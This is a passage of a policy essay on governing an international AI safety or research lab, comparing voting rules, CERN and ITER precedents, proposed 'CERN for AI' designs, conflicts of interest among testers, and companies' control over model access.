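If a proposal needs the support of members who pay a fraction q of total contributions, any member that pays more than 1 − q has a veto. That is more than 49% when the threshold is 51%, but only more than a third when the threshold is two-thirds, so a cap of 40% would no longer prevent a veto. A founder who raises the threshold to protect small members could therefore accidentally give the largest one a veto.

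In this example, B and C have to pay more to make up for the cap on A. Intelsat's method would let A keep paying 50% but reduce its votes to 40% and divide the other 10 points equally. Each of the four members would again have 25% of the power. A might reasonably object to paying half of the budget for a quarter of the power.

ITER shows that a member's voting power can differ greatly from its share of the funding. The ITER treaty lets the council set the threshold for weighted votes in its own rules. If a simple majority were enough, Europe would hold about 84% of the voting power during construction, because it would need only one partner to win a vote, while a majority without Europe would need all six other members.

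A document published by the Austrian Parliament gives later shares of 13% each for the United States and Japan and 10% each for the other four non-European members. That leaves 34% for Europe, whose power under the same rule would fall to about 45%. The United States would have the same power as India, despite paying three percentage points more.

### What the numbers omit

The index assumes that every combination of members is equally likely and that every member can vote as it likes. But a member that can leave has power that the index doesn't measure. If A pays 40% of a £100 million budget, the others may give way to keep its £40 million even though they could outvote it.

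Long notice periods weaken a member's threat to leave. A state that gives notice to CERN must stay until the end of the following financial year, so the others have between one and two years to prepare. ITER's members couldn't give notice during the treaty's first ten years, and a member that leaves still owes its share of the construction costs. The host can't leave at all. Ten years is probably too long for AI, since few governments would commit for a decade to a field that changes every few months.

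Control of the site gives the host country similar power, because the country could delay researchers' visas until the council dropped a project. CERN's council can move the organization's headquarters by a two-thirds vote, but only to the site of another CERN laboratory. An AI lab could prepare for a move by keeping copies of its work, and enough computers to continue it, in a second country.

Chips might matter more than votes or buildings. Chatham House lists reliable access to scarce AI chips among the obstacles to an international lab. If D pays 10% of the budget but makes the chips, it could stop the lab from expanding, whatever its score on the index. This would probably be lawful under a treaty like ITER's, which doesn't require members to transfer equipment in breach of their own export controls. The lab would be safer if it bought chips before it needed them, and from more than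 one country if possible.

Russia has some of this power at ITER. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia still belongs to the project despite EU sanctions. It supplies one of the large magnets that shape the hot gas inside the reactor, and devices that heat the gas. Its 9.1% share would give it less than 3% of the voting power under a bare-majority rule, but replacing its parts could take years.

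Members can also make deals before they vote. Europe and Japan both wanted to host ITER, and in June 2005 they settled on the French site. According to the European Commission (2006), each agreed to put €339 million into joint research in Japan, and Europe promised to support a Japanese candidate for director-general. Europe also gave up work worth about 10% of the construction costs to Japanese suppliers and accepted more Japanese staff than Japan's contribution would justify. The treaty required all seven members to agree on the director-general, but Europe and Japan had made their deal before it was signed, and the first director-general was Japanese.

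The index can account for a deal between members if the analyst knows about it. Suppose each member has one vote, a proposal needs three to pass, and B and C promise always to vote together. They can now pass a proposal with either A or D, and they gain a veto because A and D can pass nothing without them. Their joint power rises from 50% to 60%. Members of an AI lab should therefore have to publish any agreements they make with each other about its posts, sites or contracts. They could still make secret agreements, but would risk embarrassment if these leaked.

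### CERN and Russia

CERN's break with Russia is a test of whether a multilateral body can stay independent of national interests. Russia was an observer, not a member, so it had no vote. The council suspended its observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In June 2022 the council said it intended to end its agreements with Russia and Belarus when they expired in 2024, according to CERN Courier's *Council decides new measures for Russia and Belarus* (2022). CERN confirmed the decision in December 2023 (CERN, 2023), and cooperation with Russian institutions ended on 30 November 2024.

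CERN's council doesn't publish its votes. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), republished from the outlet T-invariant, relays a claim that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained in December 2023. CERN had 23 members then. If the decision needed two-thirds of all members, or 16 votes, the other 17 had one vote to spare.

By contrast, CERN kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international laboratory near Moscow. In June 2024, according to T-invariant, 13 of the 23 members voted to end it, three short of the required two-thirds. T-invariant's sources said a similar vote had failed in March because Germany abstained. No new joint projects could start under the agreement, and only JINR scientists already working with CERN could take part.

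JINR is a warning that a multilateral lab can still depend on one country. It had 16 member countries, but nearly 80% of its budget and 93% of its employees came from Russia, a Ukrainian physicist told Physics Today (*With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*, 2024). She also said it worked with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for acquiring, or trying to acquire, supplies for the Russian military. No voting rule could make a lab with those finances independent of Russia, because the other members could hardly run it if Russia left.

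CERN's members clearly acted for foreign policy reasons. Their decision can also be defended on CERN's own terms, since its convention bars it from work for military requirements and many Russian institutes had publicly supported the war. Critics replied that basic physics isn't military work, and that CERN had historically kept scientists from hostile countries talking to each other. CERN's director-general, Fabiola Gianotti, took a middle position in 2022. She told Research Professional News (*Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry*) that the council had condemned the invasion "while leaving the door ajar" for later cooperation.

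Before the invasion, about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked with CERN, including several hundred from JINR. AFP reported in Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024) that by September 2024 CERN expected the end of the agreement to affect about 500. About 90 found posts at institutes in Europe or the United States and could stay, because the rule depended on a scientist's employer, not nationality. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but had a year's access to data to finish their theses. CERN and its partners also had to replace equipment worth 50 million Swiss francs and 2.3 million francs a year for running experiments.

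I don't think this was national capture, because no single country got its way at the others' expense. Some governments wanted a complete break and others wanted none, so the council made a slow, partial break and announced it publicly. But the episode shows that a council of governments can't keep politics out when most of its members agree. If an AI lab's members were all allies of the United States, they might cut off Chinese researchers in the same way. To prevent this, a founder would have to include countries that disagree about China or put the right to cooperate in the treaty.

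ITER has kept working with Russia. European Pravda's *Почему РФ сохраняет сотрудничество с европейцами в ядерной сфере* (2026) summarises a Ukrainian analyst's complaint that ITER has become an exception to sanctions and that its immunities make them harder to enforce. She argues that CERN's example shows the obstacle to be a lack of political will rather than the law. She is right that governments could at least debate Russia's role more openly. But CERN only had to let an agreement with an observer expire. Russia is a full member of ITER, and the ITER treaty has no procedure for expelling a member.

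An AI lab needs some way to expel a member state that steals models or threatens staff. At CERN, two-thirds of all member states can vote to expel one that has breached its obligations. This rule seems about right, because it lets members punish misconduct towards the lab without making every foreign-policy dispute a reason for expulsion.

### Deadlock

Rules that stop one state from acting alone also make it harder for the group to act. In the example with A, B, C and D, a proposal passes in seven of the 16 voting patterns if only money counts, but in just four under the double majority without a cap.

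Requiring unanimity blocks far more sensible proposals than requiring a two-thirds majority, especially in a large organisation. Suppose each member is 90% likely to support a sensible proposal and decides independently. All seven members of a body like ITER would agree 48% of the time. All 24 members of a body like CERN would agree only 8% of the time, although at least two-thirds would agree more than 99.9% of the time. Unanimity is therefore best kept for changes to the lab's purpose, where delay does little harm.

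Europe and Japan settled their dispute over ITER's site with a deal on money and jobs. Such bargains work, but governments should be reluctant to trade away the post of a safety lab's director. It would be better for the treaty to specify what happens when the council can't agree. For example, last year's budget could continue until the council passes a new one. The lab would survive a long dispute, though at 3% inflation a budget frozen for five years would lose about 14% of its value.

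The agreement with JINR survived the vote because ending it required a two-thirds majority. If renewing it had required the same majority, it would have lapsed, since at most ten of the 23 members could have supported it. An AI lab could use both rules. Testing and publication would continue unless two-thirds of the members voted to stop them, while an agreement to accept computing from a company would end after three years unless two-thirds voted to renew it.

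CERN also lets members choose which programmes to join beyond a basic minimum. Only the participants pay for a programme and vote on most questions about it. An AI lab could similarly let ten members pay for tests of biological risks while the others stayed out. The full council should still have to approve each programme, as CERN's does, and no single participant should pay for most of it. Otherwise, a rich state could fund and control a programme that was international only in name.

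### Contracts for the countries that pay

Governments that pay for an international lab often want its contracts to go to their own companies. ITER meets this demand by letting a member that contributes a magnet pay its own industry to build it. Its treaty also says that the distribution of staff posts should take account of contributions. Politicians have a fair reason to ask for such terms, because a minister who sends £20 million a year abroad has to defend it to voters, which is easier if the spending supports a factory in her own country.

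The obvious drawback is that the lab can't always choose the best supplier. If it spends £50 million a year on contracts and national preferences raise prices by 20%, it could have bought the same work for about £42 million in open competition.

Many of a safety lab's largest contracts would be for chips, computing and access to models. If a member government insisted that its own AI company supply them, the lab would depend on a company whose products it tests, and that company would have a government arguing for it on the council.

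The lab could exclude those contracts from any promise of national return and award them on merit, with people who have no ties to the bidders supervising the process. For buildings, furniture and ordinary equipment, it could add up each country's contracts over five years and let a company from a country that had received little win a contract by matching the lowest bid, which would spread the work without raising the price.

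Members can also gain expertise. Hoos and Irgens point out that scientists come to CERN for a time and then take what they have learned back to their institutes and companies. An AI lab could reserve places for visiting researchers from every member and train each government's staff to use its tests. A small country with no AI company might gain more from five people who can test a chatbot than from a contract to supply the lab's office furniture.

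## Proposed international AI labs compared

Many proposals for an international AI lab go by the name "CERN for AI", but they describe at least four different organisations:

- a safety research lab, which studies how to make AI systems more reliable
- a testing body, which checks other people's systems against agreed standards
- a shared computing centre, which gives researchers and companies time on its chips
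- a builder of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) divides the proposals into five concepts and finds no consistent view of what a CERN for AI is for. It suggests comparing them with Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool for analysing an organisation's rivals, possible new entrants, substitutes, suppliers and customers. A builder of frontier models would have formidable rivals, such as OpenAI and Google. A safety lab would have fewer rivals but very powerful suppliers, because only AI developers can provide their unreleased models. A computing centre would depend almost as heavily on NVIDIA.

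### Designs for research

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and ITER. It would bring leading researchers together, give them engineers and large computers, and sign agreements with AI developers for access to their models. The American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups would probably start it, and other countries would join later. The paper sets no voting rule and leaves open whether governments should own the project.

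Ho and colleagues worry that companies will refuse access to their models in case someone copies them, and that the project will draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can watch systems being built. They propose restricting membership and letting company researchers hold a second post at the project. Both measures could work, but restricted membership leaves out countries that the project would eventually need to convince, and a researcher with two employers may have to judge the products of one of them. Three of the paper's 11 authors worked at Google DeepMind and two had ties to OpenAI, which is relevant because the proposal treats AI companies as likely founders.

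An older American design gives companies a smaller role. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, a May 2022 Stanford paper by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute at an American university. The United States and "like-minded" allies would fund and govern the institute together under a founding agreement, with the US National Science Foundation as its main sponsor. The university is supposed to protect the institute's academic independence.

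That protection looks weak against the American government. The institute's stated benefits include reinforcing American leadership in AI, so its purpose would already favour one member. The paper also suggests that Washington could later turn the institute into a federally funded research centre, the same legal category as Argonne. If it did, allies might find they had helped build an American national laboratory.

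The European version starts from CERN's history. CAIRNE, the confederation that Hoos and Irgens lead, attributes CERN's success to six features that it wants an AI lab to copy:

1. States found the lab by treaty.
2. The lab takes only public money, and no company, single country or single organisation controls it, including the European Commission.
3. Each member sends a scientific and a political delegate to the governing body.
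4. The treaty guarantees large, stable funding over the long term.
5. The lab concentrates its people and equipment in one place.
6. Researchers from every member come for a time and take their knowledge home.

These conditions address commercial and national capture more directly than the other research designs do. But the fifth condition works against the second, since a lab on one site gives its host a good deal of power. Hoos and Irgens also want the lab to serve Europe's technological sovereignty. No single European country could easily divert it, but together they might want it to favour European industry over safety.

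### Designs for building frontier models

*Building CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is the most detailed European plan. The lab would build large models as well as study them, and would spend at least a quarter of its resources on foundational research, such as working out what happens inside a model. Ordinary programmes would fund teams across Europe, while in-house teams would handle work that could help an attacker. The founders would be EU countries, their close economic partners and trusted outsiders such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The lab would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres.

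Under the think tank's plan, national political representatives would fill the whole board, whereas CAIRNE prefers to pair officials with scientists. The think tank argues that AI is already political, so a board that looks neutral would only invite covert influence. Two independent expert boards would advise the politicians, who would decide strategy but stay out of daily management. The think tank warns that countries with power over individual programmes might favour their own industries.

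Strategic decisions could require a supermajority of all members and a separate supermajority of the founders. Suppose the lab has 24 members, of whom 12 are founders, and both thresholds are two-thirds. A proposal then needs 16 votes, including at least eight from founders. Five founders could block it, whereas newer members would need nine votes to block it without founders' help. This would protect the lab's original purpose if many new members joined, but it would also entrench any bias the founders had written into it.

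The think tank would set the lab up as a Joint Undertaking, a kind of EU body that can take public and private money. The main advantage is speed. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, began work ten months after it was proposed. CERN took almost four and a half years from a speech in 1949 to full ratification, according to Seifert in *All sounds good except when you look*. The disadvantage is that the EU can amend the law behind a Joint Undertaking without asking every member's parliament. Hiring can also still be slow, as it was at EuroHPC, which had only 36 staff at the end of 2023 and had missed its recruitment target.

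*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Public AI Company" for middle powers such as Canada, Germany and Japan, and argues that a research centre is the wrong model. Each country would choose a national member, which could be a private company like France's Mistral, a public lab like Japan's RIKEN, or a partnership of the two. The members would train models together and sell them under one brand, much as Airbus combined Europe's aircraft makers to compete with Boeing. Governments could buy shares, lend their computers or promise to become customers.

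Tan and colleagues would start with as few as two labs and decide the ownership structure later. To protect against political capture, they would judge the company by its product, let managers make commercial decisions, and forbid permanent national quotas for contributions. They also want milestones and a plan for closing the company if it fails. These rules are sensible for a business but offer little protection against commercial capture, because the company would have its own models to sell.

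In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes the broadest coalition. A few companies and countries would combine their efforts and gradually attract the rest. They would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then work on safety together, and only then develop systems far beyond human intelligence. The United States would ideally lead. Its partners in the Five Eyes alliance and countries in the chip supply chain would join early, and China later if possible.

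No participant would have to risk much at the start. One company might commit 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%. Participants could also sign contracts that take effect only once enough others have signed. Brundage would require wider agreement for decisions with higher stakes, but he doesn't propose a fixed voting rule. He suggests leaving some decisions to randomly chosen people, because a company or country with a secret AI project might use its vote to slow the others down.

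Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further in 2023, proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a ban on everyone else, though companies could still make narrow systems for particular tasks. The proposal relies on tight security and on members caring equally about safety, and it doesn't explain how to persuade governments to accept the ban. MAGIC would have no commercial rivals to race against, but if someone captured it, no comparable lab could expose the capture.

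| Design | Members | Funder | Decisions | Companies' role | Stated protection against capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | Governments, companies and civil society | Pooled contributions | No set rule | Possible founders; supply models and staff | Security and restricted membership, mainly against theft |
| Stanford's institute | United States and allies | Member governments | Founding agreement | Research partners | University host |
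| CAIRNE's conditions | European and like-minded states | Governments only | Council with paired delegates | No control | Treaty, public money, scientific delegates |
| Centre for Future Generations' lab | EU states and trusted partners | EU, states and companies | Supermajorities for strategy | Advise, co-fund and license | Political board, expert advice, limits on daily interference |
| Airbus for AI | One body per country | Governments and investors | Left open | Can be members | Product mission, no permanent quotas |
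| Brundage's coalition | Companies and countries | Participants | Wider consent for higher stakes | Founding members | Openness, whistleblowing, random selection |
| MAGIC | States that sign | Member states | Member states jointly | Barred from building advanced AI | Exclusive control and tight security |

### Public money or company members

The proposals disagree most sharply over the role of companies. CAIRNE wants no corporate funding because it believes public funding protects a lab's decisions from private interests. The Centre for Future Generations would let companies fund the lab but not govern it. Brundage would make companies members, as would Tan and colleagues.

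CAIRNE's argument fits the medical evidence on sponsored research. The rule is also easy to enforce. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* calls for "rigorous screening" of company co-funding, but how rigorous that is depends on who does the screening and how badly the lab needs the money.

CERN itself is a slightly awkward example, however, because in December 2025 it announced that private donors had pledged about €860 million towards a new collider. The danger of capture was small, since the donors were mostly wealthy individuals and their foundations, and a collider doesn't test anyone's products. A gift of that size from OpenAI to a lab that tests chatbots would be much harder to defend.

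Supporters of company funding reply that governments alone won't pay enough. In the Centre for Future Generations' plan, data-centre firms could offer long-term discounts, and chip or drug companies might invest early in return for secure computing. Other companies could fund particular programmes for a share of the resulting intellectual property. The think tank also hopes that close ties with companies would help turn discoveries into products, which it says Europe does badly.

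Tan and colleagues make a different argument for membership. They say public labs lack investors and product managers, and that research consortia tend to divide a fixed budget among 20 separate agendas. This produces publicly funded models that few people use. A company that needs customers to survive would have to choose one product and make it work. Brundage sees people as the scarce resource. The best security engineer and the best safety engineer may work for different companies, and each can currently help only their own employer.

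The arguments for involving companies are persuasive when it comes to building models, but much less so when it comes to judging them. A lab that licenses its models or sells computing time has a reason to find those models safe, whoever sits on its board. A member company may also be sold after it has been screened. Tan and colleagues mention Silo, a Finnish AI firm that had used public supercomputers before the American chipmaker AMD bought it in 2024. A similar purchase could give a seat on an international lab to a company that the other members would never have admitted.

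A safety lab needs access to OpenAI's models and advice from people who understand them, but it can get both by contract, without taking OpenAI's money or giving it a vote. CAIRNE's rule is therefore probably right for a safety lab or testing body. A public lab that builds frontier models may have to admit companies, but then a different organisation should test its models.

Even under CAIRNE's rule, a lab would depend on companies for chips and model access. The people making these arguments also all have a stake in them. CAIRNE represents laboratories that could benefit from a large public research centre, and Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) says its team is already trying to start the company.

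### Would a public lab trail behind?

The most common objection to a CERN for AI is that it would always be behind the companies, so nobody would pay attention to it. *Tony Blair Institute AI Safety Work* puts Google DeepMind's budget before its 2023 merger at about £1 billion a year, roughly 15 times what AISI spends now. It argues that funding no lab is better than funding one that can't matter globally, and that an ordinary public lab would fail. It calls for a lab with a technical leader, freedom to hire, and the same independence from bureaucracy as ARIA.

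In *The Moonshot*, Leicht is harsher about countries that want their own frontier AI. He calls any plan short of competing directly with the leaders "sovereignty theatre", and points out that middle powers have failed for years to get close. He notes that even companies near the front are struggling, such as Elon Musk's xAI, which now rents computing power to Anthropic.

The optimists reply that middle powers have more resources than they use. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The paper predicts these countries could pool enough computing power to produce frontier models within a few years, though they would probably need to invest much more to keep up. The Centre for Future Generations cites DeepSeek, which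 made strong models with relatively few resources, as evidence that the richest developer doesn't always win.

The figure of 87 is less impressive than it looks because it includes people born in France or India who now work in California, and a good salary might not bring them home. The money is also a problem. The think tank's €25 billion for data centres comes to about €8 billion a year, less than an eighth of what Microsoft expected to spend on them in one year. DeepSeek shows that a developer can come close to the leading models for less money, but a public lab would have to do so with every generation of models.

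Tan and colleagues would start more modestly, by building demand for open models that already exist. They accept that spending $30 million on a public model wouldn't be enough to compete with the leading companies. Ten people could produce a first version in three months with about $150,000 of computing. This would test whether the partners can work together and whether anyone wants the product, but not whether the partners could build a frontier model.

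The objection is strong against labs that build models, but much weaker against safety labs. AISI has not built a leading model of its own, yet it has found serious flaws in every one it has tested. Ho and colleagues point out that researchers can develop many tests using only remote access to a model. Studying a model's internal workings requires the model itself, but an older model is often enough. A safety lab with good access can therefore be useful even if it is far behind in computing power, whereas a builder that falls two years behind has spent a lot of money on a model similar to ones people can already download.

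### A prize worth seizing

If a public lab did catch up, people might try to take it over. A thief could copy its models, its host government could send in the police, or its own managers could use its systems without permission. The danger rises with the lab's lead. A government would gain little by stealing the fifth-best model, but controlling the world's only superhuman AI might give it power over every other country.

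Brundage's plan begins with security. He wants the project to meet the highest of five levels that RAND has defined for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Removing the weights should require a visible series of decisions involving many people. Staff could report false claims by managers, and the project could replace leaders who deceived the public.

His broader reply is that countries can keep AI systems in one place while sharing control over their use. One way would be to encrypt the weights and divide the key among the members. Suppose seven countries each hold a share and any five shares unlock the system. A host that seized the building would get the chips but couldn't start the model alone. It might still copy a model that was already running, since the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. Any three countries could also veto starting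 the system by withholding their shares.

Security work also brings a risk of capture. Brundage suggests that the NSA, an American intelligence agency, might regularly try to break into the project to test its defences. He admits that little separates this help from capture by the national security state. He is also unsure whether to ban military work, and considers allowing systems meant only for defence. A project that depends on one country's intelligence agency for protection and may also do military work would have trouble convincing China that it was neutral.

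Supporters of a joint builder can fairly reply that several companies now hold powerful models with security that Brundage considers inadequate, and that a government could seize those too. But a thief who robs one of several similar companies doesn't gain a monopoly. MAGIC would remove that protection by design. Until someone has shown that a data centre can withstand a determined state, the risk of theft or seizure seems a decisive objection to a single world project and a serious one to any public builder with a large lead.

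A safety lab is a much less valuable target, because it doesn't need to store every company's best model. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a lab that would publish weaker models for anyone to use, license riskier ones to approved firms, and keep the most dangerous on its own machines. This limits what outsiders can take, but the most valuable models would still be in the lab.

### Inspectors or researchers

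Another objection is that the world needs inspectors more than another laboratory. A research lab can discover that a training method is dangerous, but it can't stop anyone from using it. An inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could visit data centres and check whether developers were following agreed rules.

Ho and colleagues describe several versions of an international body to oversee AI. In the mildest, countries report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In a stricter version, officials check each country's laws and enforcement, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. The strictest would inspect large data centres. Countries could refuse to import AI from those that failed the checks, giving even reluctant governments a reason to take part.

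Getting governments to agree is difficult. A state may fear that its rivals will cheat or that inspectors will learn its secrets. Countries agreed to inspections for chemical weapons but have never agreed to a comparable system for biological ones. Setting standards is also slow, and a rule written for this year's models may be useless by the time it takes effect. A lab can start with two willing governments, but an inspection regime that leaves out the United States or China would miss most of the important systems.

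Inspectors also need something to measure. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and count centrifuges, but there is no agreed test for whether an AI system will deceive its operators, and developing one requires research. The IAEA has its own laboratories near Vienna, where scientists analyse samples that inspectors bring back. An AI lab could play the same role for future AI inspectors, provided it published its methods in a form they could use.

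An inspection body would probably do more for safety than a lab if the main AI powers joined it and gave it real access. It would also be more tempting to capture, because its verdict could shut a company out of a whole market. The two could exist together. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency to monitor national rules alongside an American-led partnership of allies and companies to develop AI. This combination could threaten the inspectors' independence, since the countries with the most influence over the agency might also own a project that it has to inspect.

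### What governments have actually founded

By late November 2026 no group of states had created an international AI lab by treaty. The EU has come closest in name. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in Paris that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres where companies and researchers could train models.

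The gigafactories are meant to improve on the EU's smaller AI Factories. The Centre for Future Generations calculated in early 2025 that €400 million, the maximum investment in an AI Factory, would buy about 5,000 of NVIDIA's best chips. OpenAI and others were then building clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

The Commission's other main effort is AI for Science, which Hoos and Irgens describe as largely a set of calls for research proposals. It includes RAISE, a "virtual institute" that began as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million. RAISE is meant to support AI research and help scientists in other fields use AI.

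Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of playing with words, and they are right if their six conditions are the test. Neither initiative has its own treaty or a council with scientific delegates. The gigafactories will be spread across several sites and rely partly on private investors. They may still be worth the money, because a university researcher may need chips more than a treaty. But a computing centre has no duty to study what its customers' models might do, so it can't replace a safety lab.

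Other governments have cooperated without building a shared lab. Nine countries and the EU formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members have run joint tests, which let them compare methods across languages, but each institute keeps its own staff and budget and answers to its own political leaders. AISI's Alignment Project pools money from several countries but only gives grants.

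LawZero most closely matches the research designs, but Canada and Germany joined it as funders instead of founding it together. It therefore has no council where a third country could ask for a vote.

Governments have gone further with the least expensive idea in Ho and colleagues' paper, an expert commission to establish what scientists agree on about advanced AI. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The panel assesses existing research and reports to governments, but it has no laboratory and no right to test companies' models.

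## Staff, model access and freedom to publish

Even with secure funding and fair voting rules, an international lab could be unable to test the newest model if OpenAI or Anthropic declined to supply it. Its testers might also hope to work for those companies, and a ministry might hold back the lab's report. National labs already face all these problems.

### Where the testers come from

AISI needs people who understand frontier models, many of whom work for the companies that build them. Its roughly 100 staff come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express. Mint lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among their former employers. Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. Many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages for what some called a government "tour of duty".

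After a tour of duty, a tester may join a company whose models she has tested. Neither newspaper reports how many AISI staff have done so, or how many came from each company. AISI could publish both figures without naming anyone.

The pay gap matters even if no company offers a bribe. The earlier example of a company buying a lab's silence assumed that £1 of favours cost the company £2 because it had to disguise them. Giving a tester a job costs it much less, because it gets an engineer it wanted anyway. A tester on £145,000 who could earn £1 million at OpenAI (an invented figure) would gain £855,000 a year if OpenAI hired her. Whether this makes her a worse tester depends on what OpenAI looks for when hiring.

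### What revolving doors do elsewhere

Movement between a public body and the industry it oversees can make officials tougher. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. On average, the prospect of a job in private practice seemed to make them enforce the law harder, presumably to show their skill. The study found some evidence of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington.

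Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that examiners at the US patent office granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Later patents cited these patents less often, which suggests they were also of lower quality.

One plausible explanation is that the people who might hire a trial lawyer can see in court how hard she is to beat, while hardly anyone notices when a patent examiner grants one lenient patent. AISI's red team is more like the lawyers, because a tester who breaks ChatGPT's safeguards in six hours shows potential employers her skill. A manager who decides whether a report calls a flaw "serious" or "moderate" is more like the examiner. The revolving door is therefore probably a greater risk among staff who word the reports and negotiate with companies than among those who run the tests.

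Companies also hire people for their connections. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2012) studied American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by an average of 24%, although their knowledge of policy had not changed.

### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

On 2 September 2026 Anthropic put Matt Clifford in charge of its relations with governments outside North America. Clifford had led the British government's preparations for the Bletchley Park summit and helped shape the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI, according to Free Times' *Anthropic Names Matt Clifford Managing Director of International Affairs* (2026). He was the prime minister's AI adviser until June 2025, and he chaired ARIA, the public agency for high-risk research.

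Clifford planned to keep the ARIA job as well. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told MPs that officials had learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest.

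Two days later Clifford decided to resign. He said he didn't want his new role to distract from ARIA's work, while the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. Stan points out in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (2026) that the same facts fit both accounts. McDonald let him stay until 6 November on stricter terms, which banned any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic and required ARIA to report to the ministry every fortnight.

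There is no public evidence that Clifford used a government job to help Anthropic. The case is more informative about the officials who cleared him, because their safeguards lasted only days once MPs knew about them. Onwurah had asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve, and McDonald replied without giving an example.

### Recusal, shares and waiting periods

Recusal works if the conflict affects only a small part of someone's job. A tester who used to work at Anthropic can leave its models to her colleagues. If three companies make most of the models the lab tests, a director with the same background would miss a third of the work, along with every decision that compares Anthropic with a rival. A lab could set a threshold in advance, for example by requiring anyone who would be recused from more than a tenth of her decisions to give up either the lab job or the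 outside job that creates the conflict.

Shareholdings are easier to deal with. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and when The Indian Express wrote about him, it looked as if it might soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, ignoring dilution, $100,000 of shares from early 2023 would be worth $22.5 million. A chair with that much at stake could hardly judge Anthropic's models impartially, so AISI was right to want him to sell.

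But a ban on shares can also keep out good people. AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, which are hard to sell until the company goes public. A lab could let new recruits hold such shares until they can first sell them, and keep those recruits away from that company's models until then. The United States reduces the burden of forced sales by letting officials defer the tax on their gains.

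Waiting periods limit what people do after they leave. Britain has mostly used them to restrict lobbying. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs barred Rishi Sunak from lobbying the government for Anthropic, and banned the MP Tom Tugendhat from lobbying for two years when he joined a smaller AI company, according to Bicer's *British politicians under scrutiny as many move into AI industry roles* (2026). Both men could still take the jobs, and the committee had no legal power to enforce its conditions.

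Clifford joined Anthropic about 15 months after he stopped advising the prime minister, so a one-year ban on joining AI companies would have made no difference, but a two-year ban would have stopped him. Even one year away from such a fast-changing field would be a serious setback for a tester, and an unpaid ban might discourage her from joining the lab.

The lab could give staff six months' paid leave before they join an AI company. If 15 AISI staff on the top salary left for AI companies each year, this would cost about £1.1 million, or less than 2% of AISI's budget. The delay would make their knowledge of rivals' unreleased models less useful to the new employer. It wouldn't stop staff from hoping for such a job while they were still testing models, so the leave should probably apply only to managers and to people who have seen commercial secrets.

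### Whom international staff work for

Staff at an international lab would face pressure from their home governments too. The usual answer is a rule like CERN's against taking instructions from governments. Article 100 of the United Nations Charter also bars instructions "from any other authority external to the Organization", and member states promise in return not to try to influence the staff. In an AI lab's treaty, the same words would rule out instructions from companies.

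A state can still get round the rule by getting the person dismissed. In 2002 the United States persuaded other members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to dismiss its director-general, José Bustani. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but by then someone else had his job. A lab's treaty could let a tribunal suspend a dismissal until it had heard the case.

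Staff on loan from governments are easier to pressure than staff the lab hires itself. A German official who spends two years at the lab and then returns to her ministry knows that the ministry will decide her next promotion. The lab could reduce this problem by hiring most people directly, on contracts of five years or more, and by forbidding governments to top up their salaries.

### One test, from request to report

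Even loyal, well-paid testers need access to the models they are meant to test. Without a legal right to a company's next model, a lab that wants to know whether the model would help someone make a pathogen depends on the company at every stage.

| Stage | What the lab needs | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Notice that a new model is coming | Refuse, or say nothing until it has fixed a launch date |
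| Terms | An agreement that covers the right subjects | Exclude subjects, limit the number of testers, ask for a say over the report |
| Delivery | The version that customers will get, with and without safeguards | Send an earlier version, or leave the safeguards on |
| Testing | Time, computing and answers to questions | Start late, cap the number of prompts, reply slowly |
| Findings | A response to each flaw | Dispute the method, or ask for more time |
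| Report | Freedom to publish | Object that details are commercial secrets |

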